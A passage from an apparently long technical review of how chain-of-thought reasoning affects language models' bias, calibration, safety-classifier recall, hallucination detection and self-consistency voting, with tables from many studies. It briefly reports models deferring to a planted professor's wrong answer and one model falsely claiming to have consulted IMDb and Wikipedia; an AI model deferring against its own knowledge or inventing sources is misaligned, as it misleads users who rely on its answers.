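The strength of the leaning matters too, but its source may matter more. Among questions that Qwen had answered correctly without a hint, it switched to the professor's suggested answer in 84% of cases when answering directly and 21% with CoT. Reasoning therefore removed most of a strong bias, while the strong leanings in Wan's experiments were much more persistent. This is probably because a planted hint conflicts with what the model has learned, so working through the question turns up evidence against the hint. When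 the leaning comes from training, the reasoning draws on the same mistaken information.

The evidence on model size is weak. Shaikh and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models of increasing size and found that the loss from CoT on CrowS-Pairs, one of the stereotype tests, grew from 6 to 14 to 29 points, but they used only one prompt format. With the study's other format, the largest model gained 3.6 points from CoT. In Google's Flan models, the harm grew with size and then levelled off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet deferred least of the models when answering directly, which left few errors for CoT to fix, so its results are only weak evidence that CoT increases deference in more capable models.

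## Confident errors and false alarms after written reasoning

A wrong answer does less harm if the model's confidence in it is low, because an application can then withhold the answer or pass it to a person. Written reasoning often weakens this warning because it can raise the model's confidence in the wrong answers that remain, even while reducing the number of errors.

### How to read a model's confidence

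One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives the answer token. If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives "C" a probability of 0.7, its token confidence is 70%. Another measure is the number the model generates when prompted to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The two often differ, since the stated number is itself generated text.

A model is well calibrated if it gets 70% of the answers right that it gives with 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the deviation is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right:

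ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its errors. The model above is right 72% of the time, so if it reported 72% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell which answers to check. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

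CoT changes what token confidence measures. Once the model has written "so the answer must be C", it is very likely to produce the token C as its final answer, whether or not C is right. Suppose that 60% of the chains a model might write conclude C and 40% conclude B, and that each chain leaves the model 99% sure of its conclusion. Every run then shows 99% confidence, although the model would answer C only about 60% of the time. Detecting this split requires comparing answers from several runs.

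*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to compute calibration from token probabilities after CoT. *CALIBER* (2026) trains reasoning models to give an estimate before and after they reason, and treats the two as different quantities. The first estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, and the second how likely the answer it reached is to be right.

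Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call the effect "implicit answer conditioning". In their example, a vision-language model misreads a 2-inch length as 3 inches with or without CoT. With CoT, its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the reasoning converges on that answer, and ends higher than when the model answers directly. In the four non-reasoning models they tested, CoT generally made token confidence less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where accuracy rose. Longer chains tended to go with lower confidence, so chain length alone does not explain this.

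### More confidence, especially in wrong answers

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how CoT changes the probability that seven non-reasoning models assign to their chosen answers on MMLU, which has more than 15,000 questions across 57 subjects. They prompted each model to give only the option letter, and separately to write at least three steps of reasoning first. CoT raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and raised it more when that option was wrong. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the models already gave their correct answers higher probabilities, which left less room for an increase.

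The table gives the calibration error, first for all questions and then for those on which both prompts led to the same option.

| Model | All questions, direct → CoT | Same option chosen, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
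| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

The last column is more informative because it covers only questions where both prompts led to the same answer. Accuracy on these questions is therefore the same, and only the change in confidence can have raised the calibration error. The error rose in all seven models, by 15 points in the two Llamas and by 2 in the GPT-4o models. Over all questions, the GPT-4o models became slightly better calibrated, presumably because CoT corrected enough answers to justify the extra confidence.

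A model's confidence can rise even when its reasoning doesn't support its answer. One model, asked which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, wrote that bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) is a symptom, but then correctly chose it as the answer. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. In another case, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong answer with 94% confidence, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. The probabilities therefore still carry some information about whether an answer is correct, but only within a narrow range near 100%.

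### Calibration drift

If some reasoning inflates a model's confidence, more reasoning might inflate it further. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) predict that with more reasoning, calibration error first falls as surface mistakes are fixed, then rises as the model commits to an early guess and accumulates support for it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B trick questions at four levels of prompted reasoning, from none to exploring several approaches and checking the work, and had it state its confidence after each answer.

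Calibration error did not follow the predicted curve. It was 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with two or three sentences, 0.050 with structured steps and 0.015 with the most reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath describe this as preliminary evidence. They used only 47 questions, and 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence. A model may be more likely to leave out the confidence number when it is unsure, which would make the remaining responses look overconfident. They also tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B only without reasoning, so they could not measure drift in that model.

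The ECE of 0.044 with no reasoning is also impossible if it was calculated from the same responses as average confidence and accuracy. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between those two averages, which was 49 points, or 0.49. The gap fell to 25 points with the most reasoning, because accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while confidence stayed between 95% and 99%. On these figures, the model was badly overconfident throughout, and most overconfident when it did not reason.

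### Recall when false alarms are limited to 1%

Confidence matters most when a model works as a filter. A safety classifier, for example, gives each message a score, usually the probability of the token "Unsafe", and flags every message above a threshold. Its recall is the fraction of unsafe messages it flags, and its false positive rate is the fraction of safe messages it flags.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 150 safe messages and 80 unsafe ones, so its false positive rate is 15% and its recall is 80%. A service with millions of users could not block 15% of harmless requests. To keep the rate to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until the filter flags at most 10 safe messages. If only 45 unsafe messages score above the new threshold, recall falls to 45%. Setting such a limit treats false alarms as worse than missed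 unsafe messages.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested how written reasoning affects recall under such limits. They used nine datasets for safety and six for hallucination detection, in which the model decides whether a supplied text supports an answer. In both conditions they wrote the start of the model's classification and read the probabilities of the two possible labels, either immediately or after the model had written its reasoning. The table shows results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with no extra training for these tasks. Each cell gives the percentage without reasoning, then with it.

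| Model | Safety: accuracy | Safety: recall at 1% | Hallucination: accuracy | Hallucination: recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | 21.7 → 3.5 | 58.0 → 55.4 | 3.0 → 2.1 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 | 67.2 → 73.1 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | 33.5 → 21.7 | 75.7 → 79.1 | 46.1 → 28.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 | 78.8 → 80.3 | 46.1 → 38.0 |
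| Qwen 32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 | 81.7 → 83.8 | 51.0 → 32.6 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in all ten, by about 1 to 18 points. Which method is better also depends on the false positive rate the operator accepts. At 5% in hallucination detection, Qwen 32B catches 65.4% of hallucinations with reasoning and 64.1% without.

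The averages weight each dataset by its size, which makes some losses look more general than they are. Qwen 32B's 18-point loss in hallucination detection comes mostly from one dataset, HaluEval, where recall fell from 63.2% to 34.6%. Reasoning improved the model's recall on three of the other five datasets, including from 58.8% to 74.4% on questions about Covid-19. Weighting all six datasets equally would shrink the loss to about 3 points. The safety result is more consistent, since Qwen 32B's recall fell on eight of the nine safety datasets.

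The best-known result from the paper comes from a Llama 8B classifier that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned on safety examples with written reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but lowered its recall at 1% from 40.0% to 13.8%. Before fine-tuning, reasoning lowered the same model's recall only from 31.8% to 29.5%. Most of the larger drop therefore depends on the fine-tuning, and a CoT prompt alone is unlikely to cause one as large.

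### Why the remaining false alarms do so much damage

At the ordinary threshold, reasoning reduced the number of safe examples that Llama 8B wrongly flagged from 1,095 to 453. It removed 705 of the original false alarms and added 63 new ones. However, recall at 1% depends on which safe examples have the highest scores, and the false alarms that remained after reasoning tended to have scores close to 1.

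Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the probabilities. In one case, Llama 8B first gave a safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe and ended at 99%. The average probability across all false alarms also rose steadily. Some rise is guaranteed because an example counts as a false alarm only if it ends above 50%, but this cutoff doesn't require scores to end near certainty.

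Extreme scores do harm because reasoning also changes how the messages are ranked. It leads to the wrong conclusion about some safe messages, which then score as high as the clearest unsafe ones, whereas a direct answer with a score of 0.6 at least marks the case as doubtful. If the ranking stayed the same, the operator could move the threshold from 0.8 to 0.998 and catch the same unsafe messages as before. In the invented example, suppose that reasoning reduces the false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 from 150 to 50, but 30 of those 50 score above 0.99. The operator then has to raise the threshold above most of those 30 scores, and misses every unsafe message that scores below it.

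The same loss of gradation affects models that grade text. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of responses from 1 to 9 and checked whether the response that people preferred got the higher score. They averaged all nine scores, weighted by probability, instead of taking only the most probable one, so that a model that split its probability between 6 and 7 could still show a slight preference. CoT concentrated the probabilities around one score, which removed much of that detail. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each response separately, its accuracy on one benchmark was 72.7% with CoT and 79.3% without. Scoring without CoT was more accurate in 30 of 40 such comparisons. CoT mostly helped when the model had to name the better response directly, a task that may need more explicit comparison.

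Chegini and colleagues recovered much of the lost recall by averaging each example's scores with and without reasoning. On the safety datasets, averaging regained about three quarters of Qwen 32B's loss, bringing its recall to 33.0%, and about nine tenths of Llama 1B's. For the other three models, it did slightly better than direct classification. Its accuracy was never more than a point below that of the better mode. With averaging, a safe message gets a high score only if both modes score it high, and the two modes do not always make the same mistakes.

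### Fewer false claims, weaker signs of them

Reasoning can also interfere with tools for catching a model's false claims. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, asked models factual questions with and without CoT and ran eight detectors on the answers. Some detectors use token probabilities or hidden states, some use the model's stated certainty, and others compare several samples.

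CoT reduced the number of wrong answers on most tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 35.1% on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, and from 79.4% to 81.6% on TriviaQA. But the remaining wrong answers could look more trustworthy. When one model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first, it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although it had consulted neither site, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

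Across combinations of model, prompt, dataset, detector and method of judging the answers, AUROC fell in 440 of 768 setups, or 57%. About half would get worse by chance even if CoT made no difference, so this is modest evidence for the broad negative effect that Cheng and colleagues infer. The counts also leave out how large each change was. The result depends on how they decided which answers were wrong. For seven of the detectors, AUROC fell in 66% of setups when they matched the text of the answer to the reference, and in 53% when they compared the meaning. Detectors based on token probabilities got worse more often than those that compare samples, which agrees with the findings on images.

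CoT might be worth using even if it does make false claims harder to detect, because the only false claims that reach users are the ones the detector misses. Suppose CoT cuts false claims from 30 to 20 in every 100 answers. If the detector's recall falls from 70% to 60%, the number of missed claims falls from 9 to 8. If recall falls to 50%, the number rises to 10. An operator has to measure both the number of false claims and the detector's recall to know whether CoT helps.

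### Stated confidence and slower reasoning

Most of these results use token probabilities. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, used the confidence that models state in their answers and reached a more favourable conclusion. Across six datasets, six reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, calibration error was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for a reasoning model built from the same base. However, the figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on every dataset. One set is probably a copying mistake, so the count of 33 may be wrong.

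This is consistent with the finding that CoT prompts make non-reasoning models overconfident. The non-reasoning models in the comparison also wrote out steps, but their calibration did not steadily improve as their chains progressed, and on one dataset it was best, by one measure, before they had written anything. The two kinds of model differed in how they reasoned. Reasoning models often consider an alternative, express doubt about it and go back. When Yoon and colleagues removed those detours from one reasoning model's chains, leaving only the direct path to the answer, its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning.

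Prompting can produce some of the same behaviour in non-reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues gave three of them a few examples of this slower style, and calibration improved in all three on both datasets. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, but it was 0.084 in the main comparison, so part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. Qwen's fell from 0.135 to 0.091. Accuracy changed little and sometimes dropped, which suggests that the models became better at recognising their errors without making fewer of them.

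Reasoning models can be better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts and still be much too confident in their wrong answers. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that allowing more reasoning made this worse.

Chegini and colleagues compared both kinds of confidence in a single reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on the safety datasets. With reasoning on, recall at a 1% false-alarm limit fell from 30.6% to 16.8% when they used token probabilities, but rose from 10.0% to 15.5% when they used the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence still did no better than token probabilities, and on several datasets it caught no unsafe messages within the limit, probably because models reuse a few round numbers. If 3% of safe messages get the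 verdict "unsafe" with a stated confidence of 95, any threshold must flag all of them or none. In this test, the token probability from a direct answer was the best single score for a filter with a strict limit on false alarms.

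## Self-consistency: voting removes scattered errors and entrenches repeated ones

After one chain of thought, a model can assign near-certain probability to an answer even when its other chains would often reach a different one. Self-consistency samples many chains and chooses the most common final answer. This removes errors that are scattered across different answers, but if the model reaches the same wrong answer more often than any other, that answer is almost certain to win.

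### Why a long vote returns the modal answer

The right answer to the problem about Tracy's wire is 8, but a model that multiplies feet by inches gets 24. Suppose a model answers 24 in 45% of samples, 8 in 40% and something else in the rest. After 100 samples, 24 leads by 5 votes on average, but chance typically shifts the lead by about 9 votes, so 8 still wins roughly a quarter of the time. After 10,000 samples, the average lead is 500 votes and the typical shift is only 92. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so with enough samples the model's most likely answer, here 24, wins almost every time.

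Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, prove this for any finite set of possible answers, provided that the samples are independent and one answer is more likely than every other. It follows that a long enough vote has an accuracy close to:

- 100% on a question whose modal answer is right
- 0% on a question whose modal answer is wrong

The samples are independent only in that the model generates each one from the same prompt, without the others in its context. They still come from the same model with the same probabilities, so a likely wrong answer turns up repeatedly.

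Voting should remove calculation slips more reliably than misreadings, because slips tend to produce different wrong numbers while a misreading tends to produce the same one each time. This is a prediction, since none of the studies below sorted errors by cause before and after a vote.

### Five votes on a two-option question

If a question has two options, the right answer wins a five-sample vote when at least three samples choose it. If each sample is right with probability p, the vote is right with probability:

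10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.7 this is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, and for p = 0.4 it is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317. The table repeats the calculation for votes with more samples, on a test in which half the questions are of each kind.

| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 58.4% |
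| 25 | 98.3% | 15.4% | 56.8% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2.0% | 51.0% |

With five votes, the average score rises by 2.7 points, but the score on the harder half of the test falls by 8.3. With more than 11 votes, the average starts to fall and ends up at 50%, lower than without voting.

The average rises and then falls because two extra votes can change a result only when the earlier margin was a single vote. On the easier questions, one-vote margins soon become rare, so extra votes add little. The harder questions are closer to an even split, so one-vote margins stay common for longer and extra votes keep turning right results into wrong ones. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of votes in such a mix of easier and harder questions, which gives about 10.4 here.

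The same paper reports a similar rise and fall for GPT-3.5 on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to be checked, each with four possible verdicts. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples per claim increased from 2 to 1,000. For one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict in 67% of samples, so adding samples made that verdict more likely to win the vote. For another, it gave the right verdict in 34% of samples and one particular wrong verdict in 56%, so a vote over many samples was always wrong. Accuracy still eventually fell when the model discarded answers it judged incorrect before the vote.

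Average accuracy can also dip and then recover as votes are added. This can happen when the model gets the hard questions right very rarely and the easy ones right only somewhat more than half the time, with accuracies of 10% and 65% for example. Voting then quickly removes the few lucky correct answers on the hard questions but only slowly raises accuracy on the easy ones. An evaluator who tries only three or five votes could wrongly conclude that voting does not work on such a test.

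### Winning with less than half of the samples

With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority. Suppose a question has five options and the model picks the right one in 40% of samples. If the other 60% divide evenly, each wrong option gets 15%, and a vote over many samples is almost always right. But if one wrong option gets 45%, the vote is almost always wrong. Single-sample accuracy is 40% in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to predict whether voting will help.

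Results on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems, show that voting can correct many answers in this way. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM 540B solved 35.8% of the problems with one greedy chain and 48.3% with a vote over 40 chains. Voting would have lowered the score from 35.8% if all the questions had been equally hard for the model and right answers had needed a majority.

Voting should help even more on open-ended arithmetic, because mistakes can lead to many different values. This probably helps explain the gains of almost 18 points on GSM8K.

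### Backfire on hard science questions

Voting backfires on a question if a vote over many samples is less accurate than a single sample. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Bahuguna drew 64 chains per question from each of two small non-reasoning models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
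|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting hurt | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, because accuracy on a question can rise more than it can fall. When a wrong answer is the most common, the right answer has less than half of the samples, so the loss is always below 50 points. With four options, the right answer can be the most common with just over a quarter of the samples, and voting then raises accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest gain Bahuguna found on a single question was 70 points.

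An invented test of 100 questions gives averages close to Qwen's. Suppose the model answers 63 of the questions correctly in 20% of samples and the other 37 correctly in 58% of samples. A single sample then scores 34.1% on average. If a vote over many samples gets the 63 wrong and the 37 right, it scores 37%. Accuracy has fallen by 20 points on each of the 63 questions and risen by 42 points on each of the 37. Counting fixed and broken answers from one run of each method would show this less clearly, because a single run records each question only as right or wrong.

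The backfire rates overstate the harm done by voting. Each question has only 64 samples, so a 64-sample vote always gives the same result. A question therefore counts as a backfire whenever the vote is wrong and even one of the 64 samples was right. Llama's vote was wrong on 136 questions, and 130 of these count as backfires. A model that guessed at random would have a backfire rate of about 75%, although voting would do it no real harm. Llama's single-sample accuracy of 27.3% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so Bahuguna rightly treats Qwen as the stronger case.

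Backfire was most common in chemistry, at 66.7% of questions for Qwen and 68.8% for Llama. In biology the rates were 36.8% and 42.1%, but there were only 19 biology questions.

### Why agreement did not show when to vote

Bahuguna tested a rule that uses agreement among the samples to decide when voting seems safe. It draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise, it takes the full vote over 64 samples. The rule scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as always taking the full vote.

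Agreement was a poor guide to whether the winning answer was right:

| Share of samples behind the winning answer | Qwen2.5-7B: winner right | Llama 3 8B: winner right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was still wrong almost half the time. For Llama, high agreement gave no indication of whether the answer was correct. Confidence within a single chain was no better a guide, since it was near its maximum even in samples that disagreed with the winning answer.

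Bahuguna does not explain why the rule fails to beat ordinary voting, but the rule's design accounts for much of the failure. If six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually pick the same answer. So whether or not it stops early, the rule returns the answer that would probably win the full vote. It could beat ordinary voting only by returning a different answer when the most common one is wrong, and high agreement does not identify the questions where that happens. The rule does save computation, using an average of 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama instead of 64.

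*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same weakness in larger models. Fifty-three students drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, 50 for each question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's samples reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those winning answers were wrong. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but when they reached 80% agreement, only 36% of the winning answers were wrong. The students wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. In a later run with known versions, GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate.

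In this study, a CoT prompt made agreement more trustworthy. Among GPT-4.1 mini's GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement, 39% were wrong with a plain prompt and 28% with CoT. Agreement is also useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, stopping once a consensus had formed took about 20 samples on average instead of 50, with no increase in errors.

### Errors that every sample repeats

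In the extreme case, the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Tan and colleagues counted these self-consistent errors. Voting cannot remove them, and the usual methods for detecting errors also tend to miss them.

One such method, semantic entropy, measures how widely the meanings of a model's sampled answers vary. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it separated inconsistent errors from right answers well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The definition of a self-consistent error almost guarantees such a result, because there is no variation to measure.

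A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on Llama's hidden states using one set of questions and tested it on another, where it scored 0.73 on these errors. Adding the hidden states of a Qwen model that had processed the same answer raised the score to 0.83. This fits the finding that models rarely share self-consistent errors.

Different models make the same mistakes more often on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same 15 of Ding's GPQA questions wrong, and on 10 of these they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as expected by chance. Fifteen questions is a very small sample, and Ding could not turn off Claude's internal reasoning. Still, a four-option question has only three wrong answers, often written to be tempting, so when two models agree, that is weaker evidence of a correct answer than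 on open questions.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined how much of this agreement on wrong answers comes from fixed preferences, as the theory of the modal answer assumes. They estimated each model's preferences on a question from some runs, simulated independent votes with them, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in other runs. Fixed preferences accounted for nearly all of the agreement in five open-weight models. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, they accounted for 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The rest probably reflects preferences that changed from run to run, as would be expected if each student used a different prompt. Either way, repeated errors do not require any link between samples beyond a shared model and prompt.

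### Position as a source of repeated errors

The order of the material in a prompt can create such a preference. Ding reordered the options of 48 GPQA questions and took a new vote for each order, with 50 samples per vote. GPT-4.1 mini's winning answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D in only about 15% of cases, whichever answer was listed there, so some of the agreement between samples was on a letter rather than on an answer's content. Shuffling the options before every sample might turn part of this bias into scattered errors that a vote can remove, but Ding kept the order fixed within each vote.

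Long documents cause a similar problem, because models tend to overlook information in certain places. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, Byerly and Khashabi (2024) compared a single greedy answer with the best of eight sampled answers, using eight non-reasoning models and seven long-text datasets. In 53 of the 56 combinations, sampling eight answers did not significantly improve the score, and in many it lowered the score.

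Of these tests, only QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, used majority voting. For summaries and open-ended answers, GPT-4o instead picked the output it judged best out of eight. Voting did not significantly improve any of the eight models on QuALITY, and it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by between 4.3 and 7.8 points. The samples were drawn at a temperature of 1.0, so some of the loss may come from noisier answers rather than from the vote.

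A separate test gives more direct evidence about position. The models had to find which of several documents contained the answer to a question. When there were 30 documents and the right one was near the end, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases, so no way of combining them could have recovered it. In one of the paper's examples, seven of the eight samples relied on the first document when the answer was in the last.

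Byerly and Khashabi describe these errors as correlated and conclude that voting amplifies them. Both statements are correct if they refer to results over many questions. On any one question, the samples are still independent draws, but the position of the document makes the same wrong answer likely in each.

### What a trained reasoning mode does to wrong answers

Written reasoning could itself make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by switching the trained reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off. This keeps each model's weights fixed, but it tests a trained mode rather than a CoT prompt.

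Althoubi drew eight samples per question and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, that probability is the sum over all wrong answers of:

nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

For example, if four of six wrong samples give 24 and the other two give different values, it is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. It rose with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

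| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Qwen3-32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC (another mathematics competition) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

A model that makes fewer errors with reasoning on might still err only on questions that have one especially tempting wrong answer. To rule this out, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions, by a median of 0.12.

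This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions for a vote to correct. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Althoubi then compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones, counting the two Qwen models once in each mode. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for the reasoning group and 3.5 for the non-reasoning group. However, the reasoning models had much less room to improve, and both groups achieved a quarter of their possible gain. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models achieved a larger fraction of their possible gain than the non-reasoning models did.

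The concentration of errors, which Althoubi offers as the missing explanation for Bahuguna's result, cannot explain it because Bahuguna's two models had no reasoning mode. It is also unclear whether a CoT prompt concentrates errors as a reasoning mode does. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 mini's average agreement on GPQA was 79% with CoT and 80% without it, although these figures cover right and wrong answers together.

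Giving more weight to confident samples does not solve the problem either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues had similar results with PaLM, which scored 74.1% on GSM8K when they weighted each answer by its probability and 74.4% when they counted votes equally.

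### Gains on knowledge questions and medical exams

Self-consistency still raises average accuracy on most published benchmarks, and recent work finds gains even on questions where CoT itself adds little. In *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026) divided the subjects in MMLU into a symbolic group, such as mathematics and physics, and a knowledge group, such as history and law, then tested GPT-4o.

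| Questions | Direct answer | One chain | 5 votes | 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, symbolic subjects | 75.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | 85.6% | 87.1% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 75.1% | 76.8% | 77.7% | 77.4% |
| GSM8K | 46.9% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Only the gains on MMLU are statistically significant. With 20 votes instead of one chain, errors fell by about 16% on symbolic subjects and 7% on knowledge subjects. The knowledge group includes high-school statistics and electrical engineering, so some of its gain could come from calculation.

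Voting can help with factual questions. Hoshino and colleagues found that when GPT-4o answers the same factual question repeatedly, it writes plausible justifications for different options. If more of these justifications support the right option than any other, a vote selects it.

The tiny gain on GSM8K is surprising, given how much voting helped PaLM. GPT-4o solved 97.1% of single GSM8K problems in the *Scheherazade* experiments, so a score of 84% suggests that many of the remaining errors came from the prompt or from how the script extracted the answers. If a script misreads the same answer format every time, voting cannot correct the error.

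The gain from voting varies a great deal between models. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) compared one chain with a vote over five chains on MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 medical questions, using Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma.

| Model | One chain | Five votes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 61.7% | 76.9% | +15.2 points |
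| Gemma 3 27B | 58.4% | 61.2% | +2.8 points |
| MedGemma 4B | 46.6% | 49.2% | +2.6 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.2% | 41.7% | +1.5 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27.7% | 27.3% | −0.4 points |

For the two smallest models, voting did not make up for the accuracy lost with CoT. They scored 44.1% and 34.6% when answering directly, higher than with a vote over five chains.

MedGemma 27B's average gain of 15.2 points is so large that something besides voting probably contributed. On a four-option question, five votes can add at most about 22 points to the accuracy of one sample, and only if the model answers correctly about two thirds of the time and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. To average 15.2 points, most of the 7,663 questions would have to come close to meeting these conditions. The single chain also ran at a temperature of 0.2 and the voting chains at 0.7, so the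 comparison does not isolate the effect of voting. On 655 questions from Israeli medical board exams, the same model gained only 2.8 points.

The study's clearest case of scattered errors comes from PubMedQA, whose questions about medical abstracts have the answers yes, no or maybe. With the abstract in the prompt, MedGemma 4B scored 73.1% when answering directly, 56.2% with one chain and 74.3% with a vote among five chains. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula conclude that the chains' errors varied and were not systematic. That is plausible, since voting cannot correct an answer that most chains get wrong in the same way. But if each chain is right 56.2% of the time, a vote among five chains with three options can add at most about 16 points, and the gain was 18.1 points. The voting chains were therefore probably somewhat more accurate individually than the single chain, or luck contributed to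 the result.

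## Planning, tool use and self-correction: what each repairs and what each adds

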